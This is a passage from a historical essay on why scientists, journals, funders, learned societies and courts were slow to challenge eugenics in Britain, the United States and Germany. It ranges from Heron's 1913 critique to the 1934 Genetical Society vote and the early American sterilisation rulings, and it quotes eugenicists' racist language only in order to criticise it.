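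The most obvious missing prerequisite was a critic whom the other side trusted. Pearson's laboratory had been fighting the Mendelians for more than a decade, and by 1913 the Mendelians were winning. An American geneticist who opened Heron's pamphlet had good reason to expect more of the same dispute. Allen thinks lingering suspicion of Mendelism may have influenced Heron's judgement, although most of Heron's charges had nothing to do with Mendelism. For example, a record in which someone dies young and has twelve children is wrong under any theory of heredity. But the geneticists best placed to say so were Mendelians, and saying so would have meant siding with Pearson.

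### What geneticists said in private

T. H. Morgan would have been an especially credible critic of eugenics. By 1915 his work on fruit flies had done more than anyone's to establish that genes lie on chromosomes, so nobody could accuse him of hostility to Mendelian genetics. In January of that year he wrote to Davenport that he was leaving the American Breeders' Association, which published the *Journal of Heredity*. He complained that the journal made "reckless statements" and that much of what it printed was unreliable. He thought it better for some geneticists to "set a better standard, and not appear as participators in the show".

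Davenport agreed with him in a reply three days later, which Ludmerer prints. He admitted that the journal represented American biology so poorly "as to make us ashamed at times", and supposed that the editor ran short of material and put in "some worthless stuff". So in early 1915 the country's best geneticist and its leading eugenicist both thought the main popular journal on heredity was publishing worthless material, but neither told its readers.

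In 1920 T. H. Morgan and several colleagues insisted on holding the next international genetics congress separately from the eugenics congress, and he told Bateson that the eugenics meeting would have little scientific value. Yet he did not publish a full criticism of eugenics until 1925, when he added a chapter on human heredity to the second edition of *Evolution and Genetics*. There he objected to the label "feeblemindedness" and argued that the famous pedigrees of crime and drink came from families living in conditions that might ruin anyone, so the effects could be "communicated rather than inherited". He thought social reform would probably work faster than selection. He later compared the choice to fighting cholera, where people could in principle have bred for resistance but cleaning up the water was quicker.

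Eugenicists won many of their laws during that ten-year wait. Morgan's thesis defends the silence, suggesting that geneticists may have thought private criticism or shunning would work better than a public fight, and it warns historians not to treat silence as complicity without evidence. Geneticists may also have wanted to get on with their experiments, or to avoid offending funders and politicians. These explanations are plausible, but when Davenport was criticised privately, he conceded the point and carried on as before.

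The silence also weakened other critics. If T. H. Morgan had published in 1915 roughly what he told Davenport, Heron's charges would have had support from the opposing school and been much harder to dismiss as factional. Allen similarly concludes that because little criticism appeared in print before 1925, and most of that in academic journals, the public got the impression that geneticists approved.

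### The fight over immigration

Political events led several geneticists to dissent publicly. In the early 1920s Congress was considering a bill to cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe, and Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office gave its supporters figures on how many immigrants of each nationality were in prisons, asylums and similar institutions. The bill, which became law in 1924, tied each country's quota to the number of its natives living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived.

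Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins used Laughlin's own data to calculate how many "defectives" in institutions to expect from a European-born population with the 1890 mix of nationalities, and how many from an equally large population with the 1910 mix. The two numbers were practically the same, so on Laughlin's evidence, returning to the 1890 mix would not improve the country's heredity. Jennings published his criticisms in *The Survey*, a magazine for social reformers, in December 1923 and in *Science* a few months later. He also sent written testimony to the House committee handling the bill.

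Joseph Gilman, who taught in the business school at the University of Pittsburgh, took apart the prison figures. Laughlin had divided each nationality's share of prisoners by its share of the general population, so a score of 1.0 meant that the group was in prison exactly as often as its size would predict. Northern Europeans scored 1.0 or less, and southern and eastern Europeans well above it. Gilman found several things wrong with this, which Allen sets out:

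- Prisoners are mostly young men, and so were recent immigrants, because men tended to come first and bring their families later. Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex.
- He counted prisoners in 1921 but took the population from the census of 1910. A group whose share of the population had grown by half in between would score 1.5 even if its members were no more likely than anyone else to go to prison.
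- Prisons in the north-east, where European immigrants were concentrated, answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere.

Laughlin explained his use of the old census by saying that immigrants take some time to get arrested, so the earlier figure allowed for the lag. This could justify some adjustment, but he had no evidence that eleven years was the right one.

None of this criticism changed the vote. Ludmerer judges that the geneticists reacted too late because most of them had not expected the eugenics movement to matter in politics. Laughlin was also the committee's appointed expert on eugenics, while Jennings was one professor writing in from Baltimore. When the committee asked Laughlin to answer Jennings, he replied without changing his conclusions. Ludmerer thinks men like Laughlin got around such criticism without feeling dishonest, and calls them "sincere and incapable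 of being guided".

Jennings's campaign took up his time. Editors asked him for far more articles than he could write, and he told one of them that he was "not primarily a writer, but an experimenter", but he kept writing. In *Prometheus* (1925) he wrote that what the public knew as Mendelism had become grotesquely inadequate, and that the eugenicists' use of it on immigration was "perfectly empty and idle". He explained that an adult's characteristics are no more present in the germ cells than a car is present in the ore it will be made from.

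Raymond Pearl's break with the movement attracted more attention because he had been such an enthusiast. In 1913 he had told Davenport that hardly any other subject was so well suited to international action. In 1927 he wrote in *The American Mercury*, a widely read monthly, that the eugenic literature had become a mess of "emotional appeals to class and race prejudices, solemnly put forth as science". He said geneticists should mind because the propagandists were speaking in their name, and the public believed it was getting geneticists' considered judgment.

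Geneticists' recent criticisms reached the eugenics movement. In 1928 the *Eugenical News*, the Eugenics Record Office's periodical, led with an article by the biologist Edwin Conklin that summarised them. He had first read it to a New York eugenics society, with Henry Fairfield Osborn and Albert Wiggam in the audience. Conklin accepted some of the objections but thought a cautious programme could survive them. Men like Osborn and the racial theorist Madison Grant made no visible use of the criticisms.

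### Critics outside genetics

By 1916, the Columbia anthropologist Franz Boas had publicly made the basic objection that eugenicists should first find out which traits are hereditary. Instead, he wrote in *Scientific Monthly*, they had raised "nature not nurture" to "the rank of a dogma" and gone straight on to ask how each trait was inherited. In Britain, the writer K. L. Kenrick had argued in 1914 that feeblemindedness was too vague and subjective a term to mean anything. T. H. Morgan published the same objection in 1925.

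The sharpest outside criticism concerned mental tests. During the First World War, Robert Yerkes and other psychologists tested about 1.7 million American recruits. By the standards eugenicists were using, 47 per cent of the white recruits and 89 per cent of the black recruits were feebleminded. Many of these men had been working and raising families. The obvious conclusion was that the standard was wrong, but the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank the peoples of Europe. He noticed that immigrants scored better the longer they had lived in the United States, and inferred that the quality of immigrants had been falling for decades.

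The journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a simpler explanation, that people who had lived longer in the country scored higher because they had had more time to learn its language and customs. He showed that scores also rose with years of schooling, and that states with more schools did better. He knew that these correlations did not prove a cause, but he objected that Brigham and Yerkes had assumed from the start that they were measuring inborn intelligence and had never made the comparison that might have shown otherwise.

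In 1924 Horace Mann Bond, who was about twenty and would become a social scientist and college president, also challenged the Army tests and the racist conclusions drawn from them, using the huge differences in American schooling (Hektoen International, 2024). Black recruits from several northern states had outscored white recruits from several southern ones. Innate racial ability could not explain that result, but education could, because northern black children often had better schools than southern white children did.

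Brigham agreed in 1930, six years after the immigration law passed. He wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national or racial groups, and that his own study was "without foundation".

Most geneticists took no part in this argument. According to Ludmerer, many thought psychological testing too inexact to be worth citing on either side, and William Castle seems to have been the only important early geneticist to refer to the Army tests. This caution was scrupulous in a way, but it meant that the experts on heredity preferred to avoid the field that held the best evidence against the "menace of the feebleminded."

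Two other critics did not base their case on the data. The English novelist and essayist G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, having written most of it before he became a Catholic, using notes from before the war. His main target was the 1913 law that let British officials detain people as mentally deficient. He thought the category was loose enough to include almost any poor person whom a doctor or employer found troublesome, and he asked who would be qualified to judge. In December 1930, Pope Pius XI declared in the encyclical *Casti Connubii* that the state has no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime, so it may not sterilise them for eugenic reasons. He accepted that some couples might be advised not to marry, but said no one could forbid them.

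The Pope's argument did not depend on whether Goddard was right about the New Jersey families. Opponents of sterilisation could therefore use it without waiting for geneticists to settle their disputes, but it gave geneticists no reason to re-examine their evidence, and a scientist could dismiss it as religion. A footnote in *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* (Paul, 2016) discusses a historian's suggestion that Catholics supplied most of the organised opposition to eugenics in the United States.

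### Did outsiders see the fault sooner?

Insiders recognized the technical faults at least as quickly as outsiders did. Heron knew by 1913 that the American pedigrees were unreliable, and T. H. Morgan knew by 1915 that much of the popular literature was worthless. But outsiders were sooner to say plainly, in magazines that ordinary people read, that nobody had shown these traits to be hereditary.

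Boas, Lippmann and Bond had some advantages as critics. They belonged to groups that eugenicists ranked low, Boas and Lippmann as Jews and Bond as a black American, so they had good reason to check the ranking and knew many people it described wrongly. They also worked with different evidence. Lippmann looked to the school to explain a poor test score, where a geneticist would have looked to the family. And they did not depend on Davenport's goodwill, as a young American working on heredity might well have.

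The examples of Boas and Bond do not show that outsiders in general had better judgement. Most eugenicists were outsiders to genetics too, and the popular writers among them made wilder claims than any geneticist. The two are remembered because they turned out to be right. Unlike writers such as Wiggam, each could name a specific comparison that the eugenicists had failed to make.

Oscar Riddle was an insider who also dissented. He studied hormones at Davenport's experimental station for more than thirty years. In 1928 he told a conference on "race betterment" that the conditions in which a gene operates matter as much as the gene itself. Riddle kept his job, but Davenport did not change his views.

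### Critics who kept the aim

Many critics wanted to improve eugenics. In 1914 Alexander Carr-Saunders published a long criticism of the field in *The Eugenics Review*, complaining that eugenic writers were so keen to demonstrate heredity that they overlooked environment. Two years later Leonard Darwin, president of the Eugenics Education Society, warned members that "perpetually harping" on heredity made them look indifferent to social reform. He advised them to acknowledge the influence of environment from time to time, which treated the objection mainly as a problem of presentation. Carr-Saunders evidently did not feel shut out, since he was one of the five people who invited Britain's geneticists to join the society in 1927.

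Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, criticised the eugenics movement at its third international congress, in New York in 1932. He argued that economics dominated eugenics. Like Haldane, he thought that nobody could compare the heredity of rich and poor while they lived so differently, and he expected parents to have children according to what they could afford. He concluded that only a society without such inequality could practise eugenics properly. The following year he wrote that there was "not one iota of evidence from genetics" for the claims about race, sex and class being made in its name. But he never gave up the goal of eugenics. In *Out of the Night* (1935) he proposed that women volunteer to have children by artificial insemination, with sperm from outstanding men.

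The British zoologist Lancelot Hogben became professor of social biology at the University of London around 1930, and published *Genetic Principles in Medicine and Social Science* in 1931 and *Nature and Nurture* in 1933. Eugenicists liked to ask how much of a trait was due to heredity and how much to environment. Hogben went further than most critics by arguing that this question often has no general answer. He cited experiments on two strains of fruit fly with abnormally small eyes. The strains differed greatly in eye size when raised at one temperature, and much less at another. Each strain's genes were the same in both cases, so the share of the difference due to heredity depended on the temperature. If the same is true of children and schools, a government cannot use a figure measured under one set of conditions to predict what would happen if it changed those conditions.

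Hogben still thought human genetics worth doing, and recommended that people start with conditions a doctor could diagnose. Then they could compare occupations or races without "a tone of impudent superiority". Penrose's survey of the patients at Colchester was the fullest study to come from this approach. Paul points out that some of the mathematics Hogben, Haldane and Penrose used to criticise eugenics came from German researchers who were eugenicists themselves, a few of whom later served the Nazis.

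The American Neurological Association asked a committee led by Abraham Myerson, a Boston neurologist, to review sterilisation. In its report, published as a book in 1936, the committee found no single hereditary trait behind the various psychoses. It named Davenport and his colleagues, and wrote that much of the earlier research was "entirely invalid and has only historical significance". It added that because many other genes modify the effect of any one gene, a detailed genetic analysis of behaviour was nearly impossible without breeding experiments, which nobody could do on people.

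Myerson's committee recommended allowing sterilisation only for selected cases of certain diseases, and only with the consent of the patient or those responsible for him. Consent from a guardian is a weak protection for someone in an asylum. Still, the committee was a professional body, and it said that the compulsory laws had no scientific basis.

These critics were the hardest to ignore, and the movement's younger leaders responded to them. Frederick Osborn, a retired railway executive who became the leading figure in the American Eugenics Society, took the objections to open racism seriously and steered the society away from the work done at Cold Spring Harbor. The criticism led the movement to revise its programme rather than abandon it.

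### Was there a consensus?

Historians disagree about how strong the dissent was, partly because they count different things. Ludmerer stressed how many early geneticists supported the movement, and Daniel Kevles, in *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985), showed how wide its appeal was, from conservatives to radicals and feminists. The geneticist Bentley Glass, reviewing Kevles's book, replied that the record was a confusing mix of enthusiasm, reservations and outright opposition. Allen likewise denies that nearly everyone accepted eugenic conclusions as the latest science. Naomi Oreskes takes this side in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), which uses eugenics to test whether scientific agreement deserves trust. She argues that eugenics does not count against such trust because there was no real consensus, and points to objections from social scientists and from socialist geneticists such as Haldane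 and Muller.

Most of the dissent that Allen and Oreskes rely on comes from after 1920, and much of it from the 1930s. Allen accepts that what little critics published before 1920 probably had no influence on the movement. There may have been more early criticism than historians have found. *Student Satire Aimed at Karl Pearson's 1904 Eugenics Lecture* notes that they have been slow to look for it inside universities, and its own example is nearly as old as the movement. But someone looking for scientific opinion on eugenics in 1915 could have found little opposition. Paul recounts that the Dewey Decimal system placed eugenics among the biological sciences in 1911 and kept it there until the 1950s.

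It also matters what people were supposed to be agreeing about.

Until about 1915, Mendelians generally agreed that feeblemindedness was largely hereditary, and many thought it was a simple recessive trait. Pearson's laboratory published its rejection of the recessive claim, so even then the agreement did not extend beyond the Mendelians. By the mid-1920s, Jennings, Castle, Pearl and T. H. Morgan had all published objections to the simple version of the theory. Geneticists never generally supported the claim that southern and eastern Europeans were hereditarily inferior, and by 1924 several of the best known were attacking it.

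Ludmerer probably overstates how complete the change was. He writes that by the end of the First World War almost all competent geneticists understood why the eugenic programme would not work. But Barker found that A. Franklin Shull, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, was still reproducing and endorsing Laughlin's data on immigrants in a 1938 edition of his textbook. Ludmerer lists Shull among the geneticists who helped scholars driven out of Germany, so a scientist could oppose the Nazis and still accept Laughlin's data.

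The evidence for a consensus among geneticists is much stronger on the aim of eugenics, and that consensus lasted longer. In a 1924 book, East harshly criticised the movement's amateurs but called its cause "fundamentally good". Jennings wrote in 1931 that its "better considered aims" were desirable and to some degree achievable, and Muller, Haldane and Huxley agreed with that much. In Ludmerer's summary, geneticists objected to the movement in practice but not in principle. The socialist geneticists' views are therefore weak evidence for Oreskes's argument on this point, though good evidence on class and race. Most of those who rejected the aim outright, such as Chesterton, were not geneticists.

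Scientists were divided on eugenic policy, though less evenly than the fame of some critics suggests. Geneticists never agreed on compulsory sterilisation. Castle, who had supported it, wrote in 1924 that eugenics was limited to measures people would take voluntarily. Confining the feebleminded to institutions met less opposition. Barker cites Bateson, whom historians often describe as an implacable opponent of eugenics. Bateson said in his 1914 presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science that society might "with propriety restrain" the definitely feebleminded, and he called couples in which both partners were defective "social vermin". If even the best-known sceptic of eugenics in British genetics held this view, a legislator who wanted to lock such people up had little reason to expect opposition from scientists.

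## Why did journals, funders and scientific societies not stop it?

Critics like Heron could show that evidence was bad, but only editors could keep it out of print, and only funders could stop paying for more. Scientific societies could do neither, but they could tell the public when someone misrepresented their science. These bodies took most of their action on eugenics in the 1930s, about twenty years after Heron's pamphlet.

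### Journals run by advocates

An editor could have caught many of the faults in the pedigree studies by reading them closely, as Heron did. Few journals of the time routinely used outside referees, so much depended on the editor. Eugenicists edited several of the journals that published the most on human heredity.

Paul Popenoe, an early editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, had no formal scientific training. He came to eugenics through an interest in breeding plants and animals, and co-wrote the textbook *Applied Eugenics* in 1918. Lockhart and Satya-Murti, in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science*, call the journal a mouthpiece for eugenics until at least the 1930s. They say that Popenoe took control of it in 1916 and renamed it that year, but it already had the name in 1914. In a fair example of the journal's tone, the May 1923 issue has a portrait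 of a large, white, college-educated family under the title "No racial suicide here".

Critics could get into these journals, though not often.

| Journal | Who ran it | Criticism it printed |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Heredity* | Paul Popenoe, who later sat on its editorial board (Lockhart and Satya-Murti) | Albert Blakeslee's warning against hasty eugenic laws, 1914; William Castle on racial mixing, 1924 (Ludmerer) |
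| *Eugenical News* | Founded by Davenport, edited by Laughlin (Allen) | Edwin Conklin's summary of geneticists' objections, 1928 |
| *Annals of Eugenics* | Founded by Pearson, later edited by Fisher (Allen; Ludmerer) | Almost none, by Allen's account |
| *The Eugenics Review* | The Eugenics Education Society | Carr-Saunders on the neglect of environment, 1914; a letter from Haldane calling one paper propaganda, 1937 (Ludmerer) |

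Blakeslee, a plant geneticist in Connecticut, compared people with corn and wrote that success in both depends on heredity and environment together. Castle told opponents of racial mixing that they had no biological case and should argue only on social grounds. But the editors printed these articles as one more opinion alongside the pedigrees, and the articles don't seem to have changed what they accepted next. T. H. Morgan had complained about the *Journal of Heredity* in 1915. In March 1933 the Columbia geneticist Leslie Dunn was still telling Castle that it was "a hodge-podge", part science, part newspaper and occasionally propaganda. Castle replied that he would be glad to see it give up eugenics altogether.

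Ludmerer credits complaints like these with a drastic change of policy in the mid-1930s. An editorial in 1939 called for a complete re-evaluation of eugenics, and the word disappeared from the journal's subtitle. Ludmerer is too generous, though, in saying that the journal then stopped publishing biased work on people. In December 1935 it printed a favourable review of the first year of sterilisation in Germany, where 205 courts had issued 84,526 orders. The reviewer saw no serious evidence that officials were using the law for racial purposes. Lockhart and Satya-Murti report that in April 1942 the journal published Tage Ellinger's account of a visit to a German anthropological institute. Ellinger wondered whether the Nazis were trying to discourage Jews from having children, and remarked that it would have been "a great deal more merciful to kill the unfortunates outright".

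Allen writes that a reader of *Eugenical News* or the *Annals* would never have realised how much strong criticism there was. This seems right, except for Conklin's article. Laughlin edited *Eugenical News* throughout the dispute over his figures on immigrants. Pearson launched the *Annals* with his own study of Jewish immigrants' children, although Allen says that the *Annals*, unlike *Eugenical News*, did not deal with race and immigration. As editor, Pearson had to decide whether the study's comparison groups were good enough. Readers who found them inadequate wrote to *The Jewish Chronicle*.

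None of this required dishonesty. Editors tend to be less suspicious of a paper that supports what they already believe, and at Cold Spring Harbor there was nobody else to read the papers. Davenport's staff trained the field workers, filed and interpreted the pedigrees, and produced the periodical that reported the results.

Geneticists with higher standards mostly avoided the subject. Bateson and Punnett had founded the *Journal of Genetics* in 1910, and its early volumes carried some poor work on people. In one paper Redcliffe Salaman argued that a "peculiar facial expression recognised as Jewish" was inherited in a simple Mendelian pattern. Another paper classed musical and artistic ability as recessive. After 1916 the journal published nothing on human genetics for fourteen years. Raymond Pearl founded two journals in the late 1920s and kept eugenics out of both. One of them, the *Quarterly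 Review of Biology*, had printed only four studies of human genetics by 1940. These editors protected their own journals, but readers interested in human heredity then had few sources apart from journals run by eugenics advocates.

General scientific journals were more open. In 1930 *Science* published Castle's attack on a study of "race crossing" in Jamaica by Davenport and Morris Steggerda. Castle, who had been Davenport's student and had dedicated his textbook to him, showed that the study's conclusions did not follow from its measurements. He predicted that the measurements would never reach "eugenics propagandists and Congressional committees", while the sweeping conclusions would be around for a hundred years. But *Science* had also printed in full Osborn's welcome to the 1921 eugenics congress. BioEdge's *'Science' apologises for complicity in spreading the philosophy of eugenics*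 (2021) quotes the journal's admission that it and its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, "played a shameful and notable role" in making eugenics scientifically acceptable.

### What the Carnegie Institution's reviewers found

A funder can ask to see the raw files, which a critic usually can't, and can ask what anyone has learned from them. The Carnegie Institution of Washington eventually did this at the Eugenics Record Office, which it funded.

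Carnegie took over the Eugenics Record Office from Mary Harriman on 1 January 1918 and received a $500,000 endowment with it, according to DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, a document from the Office's files.

Accounts of the reviews disagree about dates. According to Allen, a visiting committee that included Dunn went to Cold Spring Harbor in 1930 and again in 1937. Isaacs (2020), Carnegie's president, says in his apology, *Statement on Eugenics Research*, that the panel that found no scientific merit in the work met in 1935. The surviving correspondence supports Isaacs. Truman State University's *Letter (copy) from Dr. L. C. Dunn*, a catalogue entry from Laughlin's papers, describes Dunn as a member of the Advisory Committee on the Office and dates his letter to Carnegie's then president, John Merriam, to 3 July 1935. Laughlin received a copy on 1 August.

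So the decisive review almost certainly took place in 1935, and Allen's date of 1937 is probably a mistake. There may have been a later review, because Laughlin's papers also include notes for the committee that archivists have tentatively dated to 1938 or 1939. The evidence for the 1930 visit is Allen's account.

On the earlier visit, according to Allen, the committee criticised Davenport and Laughlin for relying so heavily on their field workers' subjective judgements. The later report was much harsher. The committee found that the records had produced very few publications, and that the Office was spending disproportionate time and money on "a futile system for indexing" them. It thought the material was unlikely ever to be of value.

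In *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*, Dunn was kinder about the records. He called the archives pioneer work, begun before hospitals made any effort to keep family histories. But methods of measurement and diagnosis had improved, so new records could be far more accurate. He saw no particular advantage in Cold Spring Harbor as a site. He thought scientists already working in universities could probably do as much, unless Carnegie was committed to having an institute for human heredity.

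He had also just been to Germany, and in a part of the letter that Ludmerer prints, he told Merriam that the Germans had put incomplete knowledge into law and so shut off the means of improving it. He wrote that many geneticists already suspected eugenic research of having social and political motives. He wanted bodies that studied such questions to stay "as free as possible from commitment to fixed programs". This objection would have applied even if the Office's pedigrees had been accurate, because an organisation that exists to promote a policy has a reason to ignore evidence against it.

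Carnegie took another four and a half years to close the Office. Laughlin's report for the year to June 1939, listed in Truman State University's inventory of his papers, *Box C-4-3*, covers the biology of immigration and the inheritance of racing ability in thoroughbred horses. On 1 July 1939 the Office became the Genetics Record Office. Vannevar Bush, Carnegie's new president, pressed Laughlin to retire, and the Office closed on 31 December. Allen attributes the closure to Davenport's retirement and Laughlin's failing health as well as the reviewers' report. The reviewers had given Carnegie good grounds for closing the Office, but it did so only once both men had gone.

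### Why was there no such review in 1913?

When Heron published his pamphlet, the Office still belonged to Harriman, who, according to the Office itself, had worked out its policy. A private donor with a strong interest in heredity was unlikely to ask a panel of sceptics to review its work.

Carnegie employed Davenport at the experimental station, so it had some reason to look into Heron's charges. But its officers would have needed geneticists to advise them. The best-known American geneticists included Castle and East, who supported eugenics, and T. H. Morgan, who had let the Office use his name. The obvious statistical experts worked in Pearson's laboratory, which had made the charges. A panel in 1913 would probably have asked for better field work and left the Office open. The Office was only three years old, so a short list of publications would not yet have counted against it.

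The better opportunity came in 1917, before Carnegie took the Office over. By then Heron's criticisms had been in print for four years, and Joseph Goldberger's work on pellagra had undercut one of Davenport's own pedigree studies. Reviewers who read the files could have seen that the field workers were guessing. But Harriman's endowment gave the Office an income, so Carnegie had less need to weigh it against other research each year.

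By 1935 a harsh verdict had become much easier to give. Many prominent geneticists had attacked the movement in public, and the German sterilisation law had made the connection embarrassing. Davenport had retired in June 1934 and, according to DNALC's notes, Blakeslee took over his department. Blakeslee had warned against hasty eugenic legislation twenty years earlier. The reviewers' complaint about subjective field work was much the same as Heron's.

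In the seventeen years between the takeover and the review, Laughlin published his model sterilisation law and advised Congress on immigration while on the staff of one of the country's most respected scientific institutions. A review in 1917 would have made him much less useful as an expert, though it might not have changed the votes in Congress.

### Bateson's policy of separation

William Bateson wanted to keep geneticists independent of the people who hoped to use their results. In a 1911 address, he argued that scientists should be free to pursue knowledge without having to show that it was useful. He regarded eugenics, like agriculture, as an applied branch of genetics that specialists should handle.

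The Eugenics Education Society invited William Bateson to give its Galton Lecture for 1919, and he gave it in 1921. He told his hosts that he had never felt able to join them. He said eugenics had the noble purpose of bettering humanity, while genetics was "a problem of pure physiology". He thought each group would work best without a formal connection to the other. Aylward and colleagues quote him comparing alliances between pure and applied science to those of spiders, "in which the fertilising partner is apt to be absorbed".

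Bateson was protecting the credibility of a young science, and his policy kept the Genetical Society from endorsing eugenics. But it did not limit what members did elsewhere. Balfour and Punnett could preside over the Genetical Society while belonging to the eugenics society. Eugenicists already had an organisation to speak for them, so the Genetical Society's silence did little to hinder them. Geneticists who thought eugenicists were misusing the science had to say so without the Society's backing.

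### The vote of 1934

In autumn 1933 E. C. Richardson, a rabbit fancier and member of the Genetical Society, suggested that the society do something about the Nazis' "grossly unscientific attitude" towards Jews. The committee preferred to wait until the Nazis had committed themselves further. The following May, *The Times* quoted a Nazi official, Wilhelm Kube, who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 per cent Jewish blood. Richardson wrote to ask J. B. S. Haldane, then the society's president, whether this was specific enough.

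The claim was easy for a geneticist to correct. By Kube's rule, one Jewish great-grandparent out of eight (12.5 per cent) would make someone a Jew, but one great-great-grandparent out of sixteen (6.25 per cent) would not. However, a parent passes on only half of their genes to each child, and chance largely decides which half. Two great-grandchildren of the same person can therefore inherit quite different shares of that person's genes. The percentage describes ancestry and gives only the average share of genes inherited.

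Richardson proposed that the society's officers write to *The Times*. He argued that the rules allowed this, since they said the society existed to promote the advancement of genetics. Haldane had warned students in London about the Nazis in 1933, and he supported Jewish academics who had fled Germany. He told Richardson that he sympathised as a private person but doubted that such a letter was the society's business. He feared that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting", and advised Richardson to put forward a motion.

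The society held its annual meeting on 30 June 1934 at Down House, Charles Darwin's old home. Richardson proposed letting the committee express the society's views on "any question relating to the scientific aspects of heredity raised in the press". Salaman, who was Jewish and by then known for his work on potatoes, seconded the motion. He had written the paper on Jewish facial expressions in 1911. The motion lost by ten votes to five.

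Only fifteen people voted, and the motion was much broader than Richardson's original request. A member could have voted against it because he disliked giving the committee so much discretion, without sympathising with Kube. But the members did not then approve a narrower statement. Aylward and colleagues conclude that the society went "missing in action" when its authority might have done some good. They point out that other British societies were speaking up. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith had written to *The Times* to challenge Nazi race biology, probably on behalf of the Royal Anthropological Institute.

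American geneticists were no bolder as a group. They organised the Genetics Society of America in 1932, with Dunn as its first president. At several annual meetings, members discussed formally condemning eugenics or Nazi race doctrine, but they never agreed to do so. Ludmerer suggests that scientific organisations are reluctant to issue edicts in the name of science, and that scientists dislike having others speak for them. Even the well-known "Geneticists' Manifesto" of 1939 was an informal statement that some participants passed around at a congress in Edinburgh.

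### Should the societies have spoken?

Defenders of this reticence usually argue that a learned society loses authority when it takes political positions. Members who disagree may leave, and outsiders may start to treat its scientific statements as partisan. Haldane's worry about a split was realistic, because his society included both members of the Eugenics Society, such as Fisher and Huxley, and people who despised it.

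But correcting a mistake about heredity is different from telling a government what to do. Ludmerer makes this distinction, describing scientists' social responsibility as explaining the facts that bear on a public question and leaving policy to citizens. Dunn argued for speaking out in a 1937 radio address. He said that American immigration quotas rested partly on supposed hereditary differences that the facts did not support, but that too few people had known the facts well enough or had the courage to make them known. Richardson's letter about blood percentages would have corrected a mistake of this kind, although in 1934 many readers would certainly have taken it as an attack on the German government.

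The history of eugenics also suggests a better argument for Bateson's policy: a society that makes public statements may make the wrong ones. The American Breeders' Association had no such policy, and in 1906 it set up a committee to warn the public about "inferior blood". Balfour was president of the Genetical Society when Leonard Darwin wanted geneticists to vouch for his sterilisation bill in the 1920s. If the society had made public statements, Darwin could have asked Balfour for its endorsement. Because it did not, the Eugenics Society had to recruit geneticists one at a time.

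A letter to *The Times* about Kube's rule would have carried little of this risk, because no competent geneticist would have defended the rule. The motion at Down House would have given the committee a standing power to speak for the society on anything to do with heredity. Fisher became the society's president in 1940.

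## Why did courts and parliaments stop it in some countries and not in others?

Scientific societies mostly stayed silent about eugenic laws, so governors, judges and members of parliament had to assess the laws without much help. They heard similar scientific claims in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden, but reached very different decisions.

### Vetoes and early rulings in the United States

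Harry Sharp, the doctor at an Indiana state reformatory, had been performing vasectomies on inmates since 1899, eight years before the state legalised the practice. The 1907 law let an institution's managers and doctors order the operation for "confirmed criminals", rapists, "idiots" and "imbeciles", and gave the inmate no hearing.

Pennsylvania's legislators had passed an "Act for the prevention of idiocy" two years earlier, but Governor Samuel Pennypacker vetoed it. The bill let the surgeons choose the operation, and he remarked in his veto message that the most effective one would be to cut off the inmates' heads. Teaching American History reprints the message as *Veto of Pennsylvania Eugenics Law* (1905).

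Other governors followed him. *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (Laughlin, 1922) lists vetoes in Oregon, Vermont, Nebraska and Idaho, and a second one in Pennsylvania. Nebraska's governor objected in 1913 that "man is more than an animal" (*Judgment on Eugenics Law*, Teaching American History). Oregon's voters rejected a sterilisation law in a referendum the same year. But a veto stopped only one bill, and all five of these states except Pennsylvania eventually passed a law.

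Courts were more of an obstacle. Laughlin's book covers cases in eight states, and *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) identifies the constitutional grounds of several rulings.

| State | Year | Person facing the operation | Ruling on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1912 | Peter Feilen | Upheld, as a punishment for a crime |
| New Jersey | 1913 | Alice Smith | Struck down: equal protection |
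| Iowa | 1914 | Rudolph Davis | Struck down: due process |
| Michigan | 1918 | Nora Reynolds | Struck down: equal protection |
| New York | 1918 | Frank Osborn | Struck down: equal protection |
| Nevada | 1918 | Pearley Mickle | Struck down: cruel or unusual punishment |
| Indiana | 1921 | Warren Wallace Smith | Struck down: due process |
| Oregon | 1921 | Jacob Cline | Struck down: due process |

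The US Constitution requires states to treat people in the same situation alike (equal protection) and to give them fair procedures (due process). Most state sterilization laws applied only to inmates of institutions, although many people with the same diagnosis lived outside them, and several gave inmates no real chance to contest the decision to sterilize them.

In New York, a lawyer's work helped defeat the sterilisation law. According to *The Trial of Frank Osborn* (2012), a reprint of court papers that Laughlin had collected, the state's board of examiners and an asylum agreed to make Osborn their test case. He was about 22 and one of sixteen children, and the board described his relatives as degenerates who had cost the state some $10,000. A judge appointed Ellis Staley to represent him at twenty dollars a day. Staley sued the board, attacked the law on every constitutional ground he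 could find and contested the evidence at hearings over several months. He won, and New York repealed the law in 1920, according to The Inmates of Willard's *1922 Eugenics*. The University of Vermont's *New Jersey* finds no record of any legal sterilisation in that state, where the court had ruled just two years after the law passed.

Some judges also doubted the science, but most of the rulings rested on other grounds. When a court objected to the lack of a hearing, legislators could write a new law that included one. The article *Haynes v Lapeer Circuit Judge* (2009) describes how Michigan's supreme court struck down a law on narrow grounds in 1918 and allowed a new one seven years later, though the court came within one vote of refusing.

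Laughlin studied these defeats. His 1922 book reprinted the laws, vetoes and court papers so that legislators, judges and officials could avoid earlier mistakes. His model statute provided for a hearing, and to answer the equal protection objection, it applied to people both inside and outside institutions. It was also very broad, covering the "feebleminded", the insane, criminals, epileptics and alcoholics, as well as blind, deaf, deformed and destitute people, if officials expected them to have "socially inadequate" children.

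### Laughlin and the immigration committee

By 1922 Laughlin was also the "Expert Eugenics Agent" of the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization. Albert Johnson, the committee's chairman, chose him for the role. Johnson also served for a time as honorary president of the Eugenics Research Association, in which Laughlin was an officer.

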